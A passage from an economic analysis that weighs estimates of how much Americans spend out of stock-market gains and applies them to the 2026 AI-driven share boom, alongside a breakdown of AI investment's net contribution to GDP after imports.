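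The estimated effect fell much further when they dropped every county that is home to the headquarters of an S&P 500 company. The effect on total payroll was only 0.69, and the effect on shops, restaurants and hotels was 1.98. They advise caution because the dropped counties account for more than half of all share wealth and payroll, and the remaining counties are hardly typical. That caution is reasonable, but part of the original effect may also have come from the headquarters themselves, through bonuses and hiring.

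The estimates also vary a lot by state. In a version with fewer controls, Florida accounts for 31 percent of the variation that determines the result, because its counties range from very rich in shares to very poor. The effect on pay in shops, restaurants and hotels was 0.30 there and 8.46 in Washington State, the home of Microsoft and Amazon. Single-state estimates are noisy, but all ten of the states that matter most to the result had a positive effect, so no single state explains the finding. The effect was also about the same for market gains and losses, and before and after 2003.

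### From county payrolls to cents per dollar

The MPC of 3.2 cents comes from the payroll of shops, restaurants and hotels. A county with $1 billion of yearly pay and $1.5 billion of total income shows how. Suppose its residents spend all of that income and then gain $10 million on their shares, or 1 percent of yearly pay. If the MPC is 3.23 cents, they spend $323,000 more a year, which is 2.15 basis points of their usual spending. With the local multiplier of 1.5, total spending rises by 3.23 basis points. If shops and restaurants get their usual share of this and raise their payroll in line with sales, their payroll also rises by 3.23 basis points, which matches the estimate in the table. In general:

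effect on payroll = MPC × local multiplier × labor's share of income

With a multiplier of 1.5 and a labor share of two-thirds, both taken from other research, the last two terms multiply to 1, so the MPC in cents equals the payroll effect in basis points. With a multiplier of 1.33 and a labor share of 0.6, the same payroll effect gives an MPC of about 4 cents. Using the payroll effect from the sample that excludes headquarters counties gives about 2 cents. Even if both assumed values are exactly right, the standard error of the payroll effect implies a 95 percent range of roughly 1.3 to 5.2 cents.

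The calculation assumes that people spend the same fraction of extra money in shops and restaurants as they do of ordinary money. Chodorow-Reich and colleagues found in survey data that spending there rises roughly in line with total spending. Their separate test with official figures for consumer spending by state, which needs no assumption about payrolls, gave an MPC of 3.21 cents. This match is weaker evidence than it seems, because the state data cover only 18 years and the more cautious of the two standard errors is more than half the estimate.

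If spending rises in proportion across industries, the percentage effect on local shops' payroll also applies to the national wage bill. In 2015 Americans' share wealth was 2.67 times yearly labor income, so a 20 percent rise in share prices, about the size of a typical yearly swing, was worth 53 percent of a year's labor income. At 3.23 basis points for each gain worth 1 percent of yearly labor income, that would raise the national wage bill by 1.7 percent after two years. Hours worked would rise by 0.7 percent, and higher hourly wages would account for the rest. Chodorow-Reich and colleagues call both figures lower bounds because they expect the national multiplier to exceed the local one. If people respond only to gains on shares held outside retirement accounts, the wage bill would rise by at least 1.3 percent. These estimates assume that the Federal Reserve does not react.

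### Swedish portfolio records

*Stock Market Returns and Consumption* (Di Maggio, Kermani and Majlesi, 2020) uses Swedish records from 1999 to 2007 to measure how individual households' spending responds to gains on their own shares. Sweden taxed wealth until 2007, and to enforce the tax the government recorded every share, bond and mutual fund that each resident owned at the end of the year. Banks and brokers reported these holdings even for people with too little wealth to owe the tax.

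The records do not show spending, so the three economists calculated it by subtracting what each household saved and repaid from its income. A household that took home 400,000 kronor, put 30,000 into shares and paid off 20,000 of debt must have spent 350,000. They compared households within the same year, which removes the effect of national news. They also excluded shares a household owned in the industry where one of its members worked. A car worker with shares in carmakers may spend more after a good year because he expects a raise, and that would not be a wealth effect.

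A family that gets a raise may spend more and also buy more shares, which then earn it bigger gains. Its gains and spending rise together, but only because of the raise. To deal with this, Di Maggio and colleagues counted only the gains each household would have made if it had kept its earlier portfolio. This lowered the estimated spending from each dollar gained from about 53 cents to 23 cents for the less wealthy half of households, but only from about 4 cents to about 3 for the richest 5 percent.

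The study groups households by financial wealth, not income. The top 30 percent spent about 3 cents per dollar of share gains, with little difference between the richest 5 percent and the rest of that group. The bottom half spent 23 cents, but this has a limited effect on the total because they owned less than 7 percent of all shares. If everyone else spent 3 cents, the average across all share wealth would be about 4.4 cents.

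The difference between the two kinds of household seems to be their savings relative to income. People whose financial wealth came to less than six months of income spent almost 40 cents of each dollar gained. People with more than that spent about 3 cents, at every level of wealth. This fits the theory of precautionary saving, but Di Maggio and colleagues acknowledge that it also fits a simpler explanation, which is that impatient people save little and spend whatever they get.

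Households did not have to sell shares to spend more. For 2005 to 2007, the tax records also show the gains that people cashed in, and adding these to the analysis barely changed the estimated effect of total gains on spending. People in the wealthier half freed up money by putting about 10 cents less into shares for each dollar they gained. They used part of it to pay down debt or add to their bank accounts, and spent the rest.

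Dividends had a far bigger effect. In every wealth group, people spent about 40 to 60 cents of each extra dollar of dividends, which for wealthy households is more than ten times what they spent from a dollar of capital gains. In textbook theory, a dividend doesn't make shareholders richer, because a company that pays out a dollar is worth a dollar less. Di Maggio and colleagues suggest that people treat dividends and gains as separate sources of income, and spend much of a higher dividend because it tends to last, like a raise, while a higher share price feels like a one-time windfall. In a boom that mostly takes the form of higher share prices, the 3 cents is the relevant number. The county estimate is based on the total return on shares, but it falls only slightly, from 3.24 to 2.94 basis points, if it includes price changes alone.

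The Swedish estimates are less certain than their precision suggests. In an earlier version of the paper, Di Maggio, Kermani and Majlesi (2018) reported 13 cents for the bottom half and 5 cents for the rest. The study also excludes households headed by someone 65 or older, the self-employed, and shares in retirement accounts. Older people have fewer years to spend a gain, and those in the study did spend more of it, so the MPC may be somewhat higher for the full Swedish population.

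### Studies that find more, or nothing

The largest US estimates come from the Consumer Expenditure Survey, in which households report what they buy. Dynan and Maki (2001), in *Does Stock Market Wealth Matter for Consumption?*, compared shareholders in the survey with people who owned no shares. If rising share prices were only a sign of better times ahead, people without shares would spend more too. Dynan and Maki found that shareholders' gains directly raised their spending by 5 to 15 cents per dollar, starting fairly soon after the gain and continuing for several quarters. Dynan (2010), using data up to 2008, found weaker effects.

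The survey is a poor source for estimating what people spend from share gains. Between 1995 and 1998, among the best years ever for the US market, 30 percent of shareholders in it reported no change in the value of their holdings. Dynan and Maki instead assumed that every household earned the market return, but surveys also tend to miss the very rich, who own most of the shares. Baker, Nagel and Wurgler, whose work Di Maggio and colleagues discuss, found that people in the same survey spent nothing from capital gains, while customers of a US brokerage withdrew about 2 cents per dollar. Estimates from the survey range from zero to 15 cents, which is too wide to be much use in finding the true number, and the 2010 result undercuts the 2001 one, which is a good reason to discount the high end.

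Other economists compared US states and found that share wealth had almost no effect on spending. Case, Quigley and Shiller (2001), in *Comparing Wealth Effects*, used a panel of 14 countries and quarterly data on US states from the 1980s and 1990s. In the published version, a 1 percent rise in housing wealth raised consumption in the states by about 0.05 percent, while share wealth had a negligible effect in most versions of the model. Case, Quigley and Shiller (2013), in *Wealth Effects Revisited 1975-2012*, extended the state data to 37 years and again found a consistently larger effect from housing than from shares.

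However, their data on share wealth are weak. As Carroll and Zhou explain, the only state figures available to Case and colleagues were for mutual fund holdings in five years between 1986 and 1993. For the other years, they assumed that each state's portion of national share wealth stayed the same, which removes most of the differences between states that the method needs. Their measure of consumption was also doubtful because it came from a private company's estimates of retail sales, which were partly based on wages and employment. Kontana and Siokis (2018) repeated the exercise for 1975 to 2016 with a different measure of wealth and found the opposite ranking, with a higher elasticity for financial wealth (0.060) than for housing (0.045).

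Carroll and Zhou built better data from account records that a company called IXI gave them, covering more than 85 banks, brokers, insurers and fund companies. They added up the records by state for 2001 to 2005 and worked out retail sales from sales tax receipts. Measured share wealth in Florida and Arizona rose in the second half of every year and fell in the first, because retirees who spend the winter there changed their mailing addresses. Carroll and Zhou used yearly changes to avoid such seasonal swings. They found that an extra dollar of housing wealth raised spending by about 6 cents two years later, and found no significant effect from shares. The published version, *Dynamics of Wealth and Consumption* (Zhou and Carroll, 2012), also reports no link between past growth in financial wealth and growth in spending.

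This is a more serious challenge than the earlier state studies posed, but the method would miss much of the wealth effect in the county data. To avoid the leading-indicator problem, Carroll and Zhou compared spending growth in a given year with wealth growth two years earlier. The effect in the county data levels off within two years, so most of the increase may already have happened by then, and spending could stay permanently higher without growing further. Carroll and Zhou say their result is consistent with Dynan and Maki, who found no significant effect from gains more than nine months old. A slower response to housing gains is plausible, because house prices are harder to follow than share prices and the gains are harder to cash in. The sample is also small, covering 44 states and the District of Columbia over five years, and the standard errors are so large that Carroll and Zhou could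 not rule out equal effects from shares and housing. Their data are therefore compatible with an MPC of 3 cents.

### How far the estimates apply to the AI boom

All of this evidence is old. The county data stop in 2015, the Swedish data in 2007, and Carroll and Zhou's in 2005. The MPC may not have changed much, because the county estimate was stable over 25 years that included the internet boom and the financial crisis. But share wealth has grown relative to pay. Even if pay makes up two-thirds of GDP, the $74 trillion that households held in shares in mid-2026 was about 3.3 times yearly pay, up from 2.67 times in 2015. A 20 percent rise in share prices would therefore raise the wage bill by at least 2.1 percent, compared with 1.7 percent at the 2015 ratio, again if the Fed did nothing.

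Much of the wealth belongs to very rich people, and the Swedish study reveals little about how Americans with $50 million behave. Its richest 5 percent were mostly well-off professionals and owned shares worth 715,000 kronor on average, or about $76,000 at the exchange rate of late 2000. The county study is more useful because its estimate weights people by how much they own, so the very rich count heavily. If the MPC falls as wealth rises, its method would understate the average, but by less than 10 percent in simulations. It assumes, though, that rich people do about the same share of their spending at local shops and restaurants as other people do. If they spend more of their gains on things like yachts, art or homes abroad, the county data will miss some of it, though some of that spending would not add to US demand anyway.

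The AI boom also concentrates gains in a few companies, many of whose employees own company shares. In places like Seattle and Silicon Valley, AI may be raising share wealth, pay and construction at the same time. A researcher who repeated the county study with data from 2023 to 2026 would find it harder to separate shareholders' spending from the industry's direct effects. The estimate fell when Chodorow-Reich and colleagues left out headquarters counties, which suggests that this problem already existed on a smaller scale.

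The leading-indicator problem may also bias national data in the opposite direction this time. Good news for companies is usually good news for workers, so national data tend to overstate the wealth effect. But if some workers take news of more capable AI as a threat to their jobs and save more, national data would understate how much shareholders are spending. The growing share of JPMorgan Chase customers who draw on their investment accounts doesn't resolve this, because an aging population would produce some of that increase even in a flat market.

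Finally, the county estimates leave out the Fed's response. Every county faces the same interest rate, so comparing counties can't show how much spending a higher rate would prevent. The Fed was already raising rates in 2026, so the actual increase in jobs and output will be smaller than these estimates imply. The omission is an advantage for estimating the effect on bond yields, which requires the amount of extra demand the Fed has to respond to. An MPC of 2 to 4 cents per dollar covers both the county estimate without headquarters counties and the one with a smaller multiplier and labor share. Households gained $10.71 trillion in the second quarter of 2026. If that gain lasts, this MPC range implies $214 billion to $428 billion of extra spending a year, or about 0.6 to 1.3 percent of GDP, before any response from the Fed.

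## National statistics: estimates over time and by income group

National statistics cover everyone, including the very rich, and run to mid-2026, whereas the county data stop in 2015. But a country has no comparison group, and good news about the economy can raise both stock prices and spending, which looks like a wealth effect. Economists who use national figures try to address this by studying how spending moves with wealth over several decades, after adjusting for income.

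### Target spending and actual spending

Davis and Palumbo (2001), in *A Primer on the Economics and Time Series Econometrics of Wealth Effects*, explain the standard method. They first estimated how much households eventually spend at a given level of income and wealth, using US data from 1960 to early 2000:

target spending = 0.68 × income + 0.89 × government transfers + 0.039 × wealth

Transfers are payments such as Social Security, income is all other after-tax income, and wealth is everything households own minus their debts. The last number in the equation is the MPC out of wealth, so if wealth rises by $1 trillion and income stays the same, target spending rises by $39 billion a year. Davis and Palumbo divided everything by income before estimating the equation because series that all grow with the economy can look related by accident.

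People take time to change their habits, so actual spending can differ from the target. An error-correction equation describes how it catches up:

growth in spending = constant + speed × last quarter's gap + other influences + unexplained part

In symbols, with C for actual spending and C* for target spending:

Δ log C(t) = a + s × [log C(t−1) − log C*(t−1)] + b × X(t) + u(t)

The left side is the growth of spending in quarter t. X(t) stands for other things that affect spending in the short run, such as unemployment and interest rates. The speed s should be negative so that spending grows faster when it is below its target. The gap in the square brackets is then negative, and multiplying it by s gives a positive number.

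One of Davis and Palumbo's estimates of s is −0.13, which means that households close 13 percent of the remaining gap between actual and target spending each quarter, or about 43 percent of the original gap in a year and 67 percent in two. A $10 trillion gain in wealth would raise target spending by $390 billion, and actual spending would rise by about $170 billion after one year and $260 billion after two. A brief jump in share prices would therefore have little effect on the national figures.

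### From six cents to almost nothing

Davis and Palumbo's estimates of the MPC out of wealth range from 3.0 to 6.5 cents per dollar, depending on choices that look minor. The biggest difference comes from whether income includes dividends, interest and rent. These are returns on wealth, so counting them as income attributes part of the effect of wealth to income. When Davis and Palumbo left them out, the MPC rose from 3.9 to 6.3 cents. When they also separated shares from other wealth, the MPC for shares was 5.7 cents in one version and 3.8 in another.

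Americans saved 6.5 percent of their after-tax income at the start of 1995 and 0.3 percent in early 2000. Davis and Palumbo calculated that the unusual growth in wealth over those years added $250 billion to $500 billion to yearly spending. About $300 billion, near the low end of that range, would account for the whole fall in saving.

The estimate of s, the speed of adjustment, was less certain. In some versions of the equation, it was not statistically distinguishable from zero. If s is zero, households do not raise their spending toward the target, so the gap has to close through a fall in wealth or a change in income.

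Martin Lettau and Sydney Ludvigson argued in 2004 that when wealth is high compared with spending and income, most of the adjustment comes from wealth, as share prices tend to fall over the following years. They estimated that most swings in household wealth since the Second World War were temporary and had almost no connection with spending, but that lasting gains raised spending by about the usual amount. For example, if people spend 4 cents of each dollar of lasting gains, and only a quarter of a typical gain lasts, they spend an average of 1 cent per dollar gained.

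Davis and Palumbo had considered this possibility and found it implausible, because anyone could then make money by selling shares whenever wealth was unusually high. But Lettau and Ludvigson found that the gap helped to predict share returns in their data. Lettau, Ludvigson and Barczi (2001) replied that Davis and Palumbo's method could not show how quickly spending adjusts, and that a more suitable method gave little sign of slow adjustment. The long-run relationship is also open to question, because standard tests can't confirm that spending, income and assets share a common trend when the measures of all three fit together in a single household budget.

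This dispute matters for the AI boom because the size of the wealth effect may depend on whether shareholders expect their gains to last. Higher profits drove this year's gains, so there is reason to expect them to last longer than gains driven by enthusiasm alone. But shareholders can't be sure they will, and prices have already slipped from their October peak.

### How a successful central bank hides the effect

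National data have a further weakness. In Caballero and Simsek's model, if the Fed fully offsets shareholders' extra demand, the wealth effect shows up only in a higher interest rate.

Crawley and Gamber's results suggest that higher rates reduce spending mainly by reducing jobs and pay. In that case, shareholders spend more while other people earn less, so total consumption may not change even though households as a group spend a larger share of their income. An equation for consumption relative to income can still detect this, but an equation for consumption growth alone may miss it.

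Davis and Palumbo's results fit this explanation. Consumption relative to income moved toward its target in every version of their equation, but consumption growth clearly did so only when they added interest rates, unemployment, expected income growth and consumer confidence. Other explanations are possible, since income can also adjust. Still, a finding that share prices don't predict consumption growth is weak evidence against a wealth effect, and little evidence on whether share prices affect bond yields.

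### Why a dollar may matter less when the rich own it

The standard equation began to overpredict spending after the financial crisis. *Wealth Heterogeneity and Consumer Spending*, a Federal Reserve staff note by Beach, Gamber and Moran (2025), estimated an MPC of 3.5 cents using data from 1964 to 2011. From 2012 to 2019, Americans spent about 4.5 percent less than the equation predicted with that MPC. When Beach and colleagues let the MPC change in 2012, it fell from 3.3 to 2.7 cents.

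They suspected that the reason was who had gained the wealth. The Fed's Distributional Financial Accounts estimate how much different groups of households own in each quarter since 1989. The top 20 percent by income held about 10 percentage points more of all wealth at the end of 2024 than in 1989, and shares account for much of that increase. Beach and colleagues therefore split wealth into two parts:

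(spending − transfers) ÷ (income − transfers) = constant + 0.008 × top 20 percent's wealth ÷ (income − transfers) + 0.075 × everyone else's wealth ÷ (income − transfers)

An extra dollar of wealth raised spending by 0.8 cents among the top 20 percent and by 7.5 cents among everyone else. The growing concentration of wealth explained 94 percent of the decline in the marginal propensity to consume and about 89 percent of the shortfall in spending from 2012 to 2019.

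These figures cover all kinds of wealth, so they need adjusting for the ownership of shares. According to RSM's *Surging equities and the trickle-up economy* (2026), an analysis by an accounting and consulting firm, the top 20 percent by income hold 87 percent of shares and mutual funds, about $53 trillion, and everyone else holds about $8 trillion. The average MPC is then:

0.87 × 0.8 + 0.13 × 7.5 = 1.7 cents

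More than half of the extra spending comes from the group that owns 13 percent of the shares. RSM's ownership figures leave out workplace retirement accounts, which middle-income households are more likely to have. Beach and colleagues include those accounts. Their figures imply that the top group owns about four-fifths of all shares, which raises the average to 2.1 cents.

Both averages are based on the assumption that people spend as much of a dollar of share gains as of a dollar of housing gains. Beach and colleagues estimated separate MPCs of just over 1 cent for shares and about 5 cents for housing. Ownership explained almost half of the difference. The rest might reflect the cost of selling or a belief that share gains are less likely to last.

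The 0.8-cent estimate is less certain than it looks, because Beach and colleagues inferred each group's MPC from movements in total national spending, without observing what rich people spend. Tight credit and households' efforts to pay down debt may have held back spending in the 2010s, when the rich were gaining most. If so, the estimated MPC of the rich is too low. The estimate also uses data from the 2010s, so its good fit in those years is not a successful forecast.

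The Swedish records track individual households, and the richest 5 percent of them spent about 3 cents per dollar of share gains, nearly four times the 0.8 cents for Beach and colleagues' top group. The Swedish study ranks people by wealth, while Beach and colleagues rank them by income. A retired couple with $2 million in shares and a modest pension would be near the top by wealth but could be in the bottom 80 percent by income, so some of that group's 7.5 cents may come from wealthy retirees. The Swedish study is old and excludes the elderly, but it measures the response more directly, so 0.8 cents is more likely to be too low than too high for rich Americans.

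### Did wealth produce half of the growth in spending?

*Are stock market valuations fuelling US consumption?*, a Bank of France article by Bigot and Espic (2026), estimates an error-correction model of US consumption on quarterly data from 1990 to 2019. The long-run part relates consumption to income and to the wealth of the top 20 percent and the bottom 80 percent, as in Beach and colleagues' work. The short-run part adds the growth of income, government transfers, household borrowing and the S&P 500, along with the change in unemployment. House prices had no significant short-run effect once the model included borrowing.

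Bigot and Espic then used the model to break down recent consumption growth. Consumption rose by 2.1 percent in 2025, despite higher tariffs and inflation, and rising household wealth accounted for about half of that growth, a contribution close to its level just before the 2008 financial crisis. A summary in Econbrowser's *How Much Is the Stock Market Boom Fueling Consumption?* (2026) refers to half of consumption, but the estimate is for half of consumption growth. Half of 2.1 percent is about 1 percent of consumer spending, or roughly $220 billion a year.

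The size of the share gains provides a check on this. Household shareholdings rose from $55.2 trillion to $64.5 trillion during 2025, according to the Federal Reserve's *Financial Accounts of the United States* (2026). Bigot and Espic's growth rate excludes inflation, so the gain should too. With inflation at about 3 percent, the real gain was about $7.6 trillion. Home values rose by only 2 percent, less than inflation, so shares produced most of the real increase in wealth. Dividing $220 billion by $7.6 trillion gives an MPC of 2.9 cents per dollar.

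That is close to the county estimate of 3.2 cents. At 3.2 cents, share gains would explain about 55 percent of the growth in spending, compared with about 30 percent at 1.7 cents and about 20 percent at 1.2 cents. Some of the extra spending in 2025 came from earlier gains, but this makes little difference to these percentages because shareholdings also rose by $7.7 trillion in 2023 and $8.9 trillion in 2024.

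"About half" is therefore possible, but at the high end of what the national data support. Because the model includes the S&P 500 directly, some of the spending it attributes to share prices may have come from good economic news. The model also assumes that households in 2025 behaved as they had before the pandemic.

Krishna Guha of the research firm Evercore ISI made a similar claim in September 2026. Peck and Phillips quote him as saying that wealth effects are driving half of all growth in consumption. Their newsletter also cites the Fed estimate that each extra dollar of wealth raises spending by a penny, which is hard to reconcile with Guha's claim. At that rate, a gain of about $22 trillion would add 1 percent to spending. Household shareholdings rose by $18.8 trillion in the year and a half to mid-2026.

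### Forecasters' changing numbers

Oxford Economics, a forecasting company, has published three different estimates of the wealth effect in 18 months. In March 2025, its *US wealth effects are packing a larger punch than ever* (2025) estimated 14 cents per dollar of financial wealth and 9 cents per dollar of housing wealth. That October, its economist Bernard Yaros estimated 5 cents for shares and 4 cents for housing, according to the Fortune article *It's getting harder to separate the stock market from the economy* (Ma, 2025). By September 2026, its *US Wealth effects are a major swing factor for the consumer outlook* (2026) estimated 4 cents for shares and 2 cents for housing.

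Financial wealth includes bank deposits, bonds and pensions as well as shares, so the 14 cents isn't directly comparable with the later figures, but this difference in coverage doesn't explain the gap. Shares were about 45 percent of households' financial assets at the end of 2025. If people spend 5 cents per dollar of shares, they would have to spend more than 20 cents per dollar of their other financial assets to average 14, which is implausible for bank deposits and pension rights.

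Ma's article also mixes up an elasticity and an MPC. Ma wrote that a 1 percent rise in share wealth raises consumer spending by 0.05 percent, and then treated this as the same thing as 5 cents per dollar. To convert an elasticity into an MPC, divide it by the ratio of wealth to consumption. At the end of 2025, 1 percent of share wealth was $645 billion, and 0.05 percent of consumer spending was about $10.5 billion:

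10.5 ÷ 645 = 0.016, or 1.6 cents per dollar

A marginal propensity to consume (MPC) of 5 cents on the dollar corresponds to an elasticity of about 0.15, three times the number in the article. Yaros probably meant 5 cents, because he expected a year of gains on technology shares to add nearly $250 billion to spending. That requires gains of about $5 trillion at 5 cents, but more than $15 trillion at 1.6 cents, which is well above what households gained on all their shares in 2025.

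The table applies the main national estimates to the $10.71 trillion that households gained on shares in the second quarter of 2026, assuming the gain lasts and the Fed does not react. Consumer spending was about $22 trillion a year.

| Estimate | Cents per dollar | Extra yearly spending ($ billion) | Percent of consumer spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beach and colleagues, shares | 1.2 | 130 | 0.6 |
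| Beach and colleagues, weighted by ownership of shares | 1.7 | 180 | 0.8 |
| Davis and Palumbo, all wealth | 3.9 | 420 | 1.9 |
| Oxford Economics, September 2026, shares | 4 | 430 | 1.9 |
| Oxford Economics, March 2025, financial wealth | 14 | 1,500 | 6.8 |

### Has the effect become stronger?

Yaros put the MPC from shares at less than 2 cents in 2010 and expected it to keep rising. Bigot and Espic also think consumption is becoming more sensitive to financial markets, but Beach and colleagues conclude that swings in asset prices now move consumption less than they used to.

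Part of the disagreement arises because some estimates measure spending per dollar of wealth gained and others measure the response to a percentage rise in share prices. The second can rise while the first falls, because share wealth has grown relative to spending. In the late 1990s, Davis and Palumbo's measure of share wealth was about 1.8 times yearly consumer spending. By mid-2026 the ratio was about 3.4. With a constant MPC of 3 cents per dollar, a 10 percent rise in share prices would have added about 0.5 percent to spending then and would add about 1 percent now. Even if the MPC had fallen by a fifth, as Beach and colleagues found for all wealth, the response would be about one and a half times as large as in the 1990s.

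Shares also made up a record 33 percent of American household wealth at the end of 2025, compared with about 27 percent at the peak of the internet boom in 2000, according to Axios' *Stocks drive record share of American wealth* (2026). This increase is the best argument for a stronger wealth effect, and it holds even if people's behavior hasn't changed.

The retirement explanation is reasonable but harder to test. Retirees rely on their savings and have fewer years left to spend a gain. JPMorgan's own research found that investment accounts fund nearly 7 percent of US household spending, and Randall notes in *Investment accounts fund nearly 7% of US household spending, JPMorgan finds* (2026) that this money matters most for retirees. In the three months to April 2026, 8.2 percent of people moved money from investments into checking accounts, according to International Business Times' *Withdrawals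 From Investing Accounts Are Funding More American Spending* (2026). Higher-income people aged 65 and over led the increase in withdrawals, but Peck and Phillips report that the increase reached every age and income group, so aging can't be the whole explanation.

These figures show how much people withdraw, not how much more they withdraw because share prices rose. A retiree who takes out $40,000 a year whatever the market does shows no wealth effect. Beach and colleagues also split wealth by age group, which explained less about spending than splitting it by income group.

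Wider ownership is a weaker argument, although ownership did widen during the pandemic. *58% of Americans Own Stocks* (Beren, 2026) reports that 58 percent of families in the Fed's Survey of Consumer Finances owned shares in 2022, up from 53 percent in 2019, and that the proportion who owned individual companies' shares directly rose from 15 to 21 percent. *Fewer Families Own Stocks Directly* (Beren, 2026), which uses the latest survey, reports that direct ownership had fallen to 19 percent by 2025, although the typical direct holding had grown by 83 percent to $30,000.

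The new shareholders own too little to change the total much, since the bottom half of households by wealth hold less than 1 percent of all shares. *Economic Heterogeneity Indicators*, a New York Fed report (Chakrabarti, Emanuel and colleagues, 2026), shows that wealth has grown especially fast since 2019 for people under 40 and for the bottom half. Since 2023, however, financial assets have grown fastest for households with high incomes and high wealth. The AI boom has mostly enriched people who already owned a lot of shares. High-income households have also increased their spending more than other groups since 2023, which is consistent with a wealth effect, though faster pay growth could also explain it.

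### The fall of 2022

Households lost $7.78 trillion on shares in the second quarter of 2022, which allows a rough test of all these estimates. Consumer spending was then about $17.5 trillion a year. At 1.7 cents per dollar, the loss would eventually have reduced spending by about $130 billion, or 0.8 percent. At 3.2 cents, the reduction would have been about $250 billion, or 1.4 percent. At 14 cents, it would have been about $1.1 trillion, or 6 percent, a far deeper fall than in the recession of 2008 and 2009.

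After inflation, spending kept growing through the second half of 2022, at a yearly rate of roughly 1 to 2 percent. Households were saving only about 3 percent of their income that summer, when a strong wealth effect should have led them to save more. This is good evidence against an MPC of 14 cents, but it can't distinguish 1 cent from 3, because other changes in the economy could easily hide a 1.4 percent reduction in spending spread over two years.

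Several other things were also supporting spending. According to the Federal Reserve's *Financial Accounts of the United States* (2022), household wealth fell by $6.1 trillion that quarter, less than the loss on shares, partly because homes were still gaining value. Households were also adding to their debt at an annual rate of 7.4 percent. The Dutch bank ING pointed out that the economy had recovered all the jobs it lost in the pandemic, that house prices were more than 40 percent above their pre-pandemic level, and that the S&P 500 was still about 20 percent above its own. Bigot and Espic also cite the savings that people had built up during the pandemic.

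The timing of earlier gains also helped sustain spending. Share prices had risen sharply in 2020 and 2021, and in an error-correction model households would still have been raising their spending toward a higher target when prices fell. The fall lowered the target, which narrowed or closed the gap without a cut in spending. Caballero and Simsek's estimate that high asset prices in 2021 raised output in 2022 relies on the same kind of delay.

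The loss also proved temporary. Household shareholdings grew by $7.7 trillion in 2023, about as much as they had fallen in that one quarter. People who ignored the fall were right to do so, which fits Lettau and Ludvigson's view that households respond mainly to lasting changes. Oxford Economics holds that losses affect spending more than gains do, particularly on big purchases, but the county data showed no such difference and 2022 offers little evidence of one.

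A similar fall now would do more damage. If share prices dropped 20 percent from their mid-2026 level and stayed there, households would lose about $15 trillion, nearly twice the loss of that quarter in 2022. Spending would eventually be about 1.1 percent lower if households cut it by 1.7 cents for each dollar of lost wealth, and 2.2 percent lower if they cut it by 3.2 cents. Households would also have less to fall back on, since the pandemic savings are mostly gone and RSM put the saving rate at only 3 percent in July.

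## National accounts: separating AI investment from share-price gains

AI investment and share prices have risen together since 2023, and both increases add to demand. The national accounts, the official statistics on a country's output and spending, separate their effects only roughly. AI investment appears under investment, but much of it pays for foreign equipment, which adds nothing to US output. Shareholders' extra spending appears under consumption, mixed in with everyone else's, so economists must estimate it.

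### The GDP identity

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of what a country produces. The Bureau of Economic Analysis calculates it by adding up spending:

GDP = C + I + G + X − M

C is consumer spending, I is investment (including home building and changes in inventories), G is government purchases, X is exports and M is imports. The bureau subtracts imports because C, I and G include foreign goods that Americans buy. When a company spends $4 million on servers from Mexico, investment and imports both rise by $4 million and GDP stays the same. The subtraction only removes output that the US did not produce, though news reports often call it a drag from imports.

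The wealth effect appears under consumption (C). If a shareholder spends $50,000 of her gains on a new kitchen, consumption rises by $50,000, and GDP rises by that amount minus the cost of any imported oven or tiles.

A data center contains far more foreign goods than a kitchen does. Furman assumes that about 90 percent of the computers, 80 percent of the communication equipment and 10 percent of the construction is imported. If a $1 billion data center consists of $700 million of computers, $100 million of communication equipment and $200 million of construction, imports are $730 million ($630 million + $80 million + $20 million) and US output rises by only $270 million.

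The same sum works for the whole country. By the third quarter of 2026, AI investment was 1.3 percent of GDP above its 2015–2022 trend, or about $440 billion a year. Furman assumes that 75 percent of the extra spending went on imports:

1.3 − 0.75 × 1.3 = 0.3 percent of GDP

That leaves about $110 billion a year of extra demand for US output. Total AI investment is larger, at about 2.5 percent of GDP, but companies would have bought many of the computers and much of the network equipment without the boom.

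The remainder is about 0.5 percent of GDP if the import share is 65 percent, and 0.2 percent if it is 85 percent. Furman thinks the true share could be above 75 percent. Federal Reserve data in *Technology Shocks, the AI Boom, and the U.S. Current Account, Accessible Data* (2026) show that imports were near 70 percent of US spending on all equipment in 2025, so 75 percent for AI investment is plausible. Minneapolis Fed economist Michael Waugh estimated that the 2025 goods trade deficit would have been about $200 billion smaller without the AI boom, according to Axios' *The AI boom's hidden cost* (2026). That is about 0.6 percent of GDP, which fits with roughly 1 percent by late 2026, since AI investment kept growing.

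The import share could overstate the foreign content for two reasons. First, *Much more than microchips* (Horwich, 2026) explains that Mexico is both a major source of AI-related imports and a destination for growing US exports of AI goods. If a US-made part goes to Mexico and comes back inside a server, the server's full price counts as an import, even though Americans made some of it. Second, US companies design many of the chips that Asian factories make, and *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga, 2026) points out that official statistics may miss some of the profits on that design work.

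Whether equipment is imported matters less for the bond market than for GDP. A company needs the same amount of money for a $4 million server from Mexico as for one from Texas, and if it borrows the money, it adds just as much to the supply of bonds. AI investment could therefore put more upward pressure on yields through borrowing than its small effect on US output suggests.

### No line for AI

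The national accounts have no category for AI, so economists have to construct their own measures. In *Estimating Aggregate Data Center Investment with Project-level Data*, Brandsaas, Garcia and three other Federal Reserve economists (2025) added spending on data center buildings to business spending on computers above its 2015–2022 trend. The trend represents purchases, such as laptops and printers, that firms would have made anyway. If firms bought many more ordinary laptops than the trend predicts, this method would count the increase as data center investment. The economists left out software because its recent growth may reflect other uses of AI. Furman uses the same trend period but also includes communication equipment.

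*The AI Buildout and the Economy* (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026), another Federal Reserve staff study, uses a broader measure. It adds up investment in software, data centers, power facilities and computers, then subtracts net imports of computers and parts. Some of those imports are consumer goods, so the study multiplies the import figure by the share of capital goods in imports of capital and consumer goods. Soto and colleagues acknowledge that their measure includes power lines and software unrelated to AI.

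Economists usually report how much each category adds to the growth of GDP:

contribution to growth ≈ share of GDP × growth rate

Business investment in computers grew at an annual rate of 37.4 percent in the third quarter of 2026, according to *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment* (Rainey, 2026). A category that makes up 1 percent of GDP and grows at that rate adds 0.37 percentage points to GDP growth. Because US quarterly growth rates are annualized, this raises GDP by only about 0.09 percent in that quarter.

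If companies kept AI investment at $840 billion a year, it would stop adding to growth but would still support the level of demand. Similarly, the wealth effect speeds up consumption growth only while shareholders are adjusting to new gains, after which consumption stays higher but grows no faster. Using Bigot and Espic's estimate that wealth produced about half of consumption growth in 2025, the economist Menzie Chinn calculated in Econbrowser's *“Core GDP” and AI Related Imports and Investment Contribution to GDP* (2026) that flat real household wealth in 2026 would lower consumption growth by about one percentage point and GDP growth by about two-thirds of a point. The output gap, and so interest rates, depend more on the level of demand than on its growth.

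### Why "92 percent of growth" is misleading

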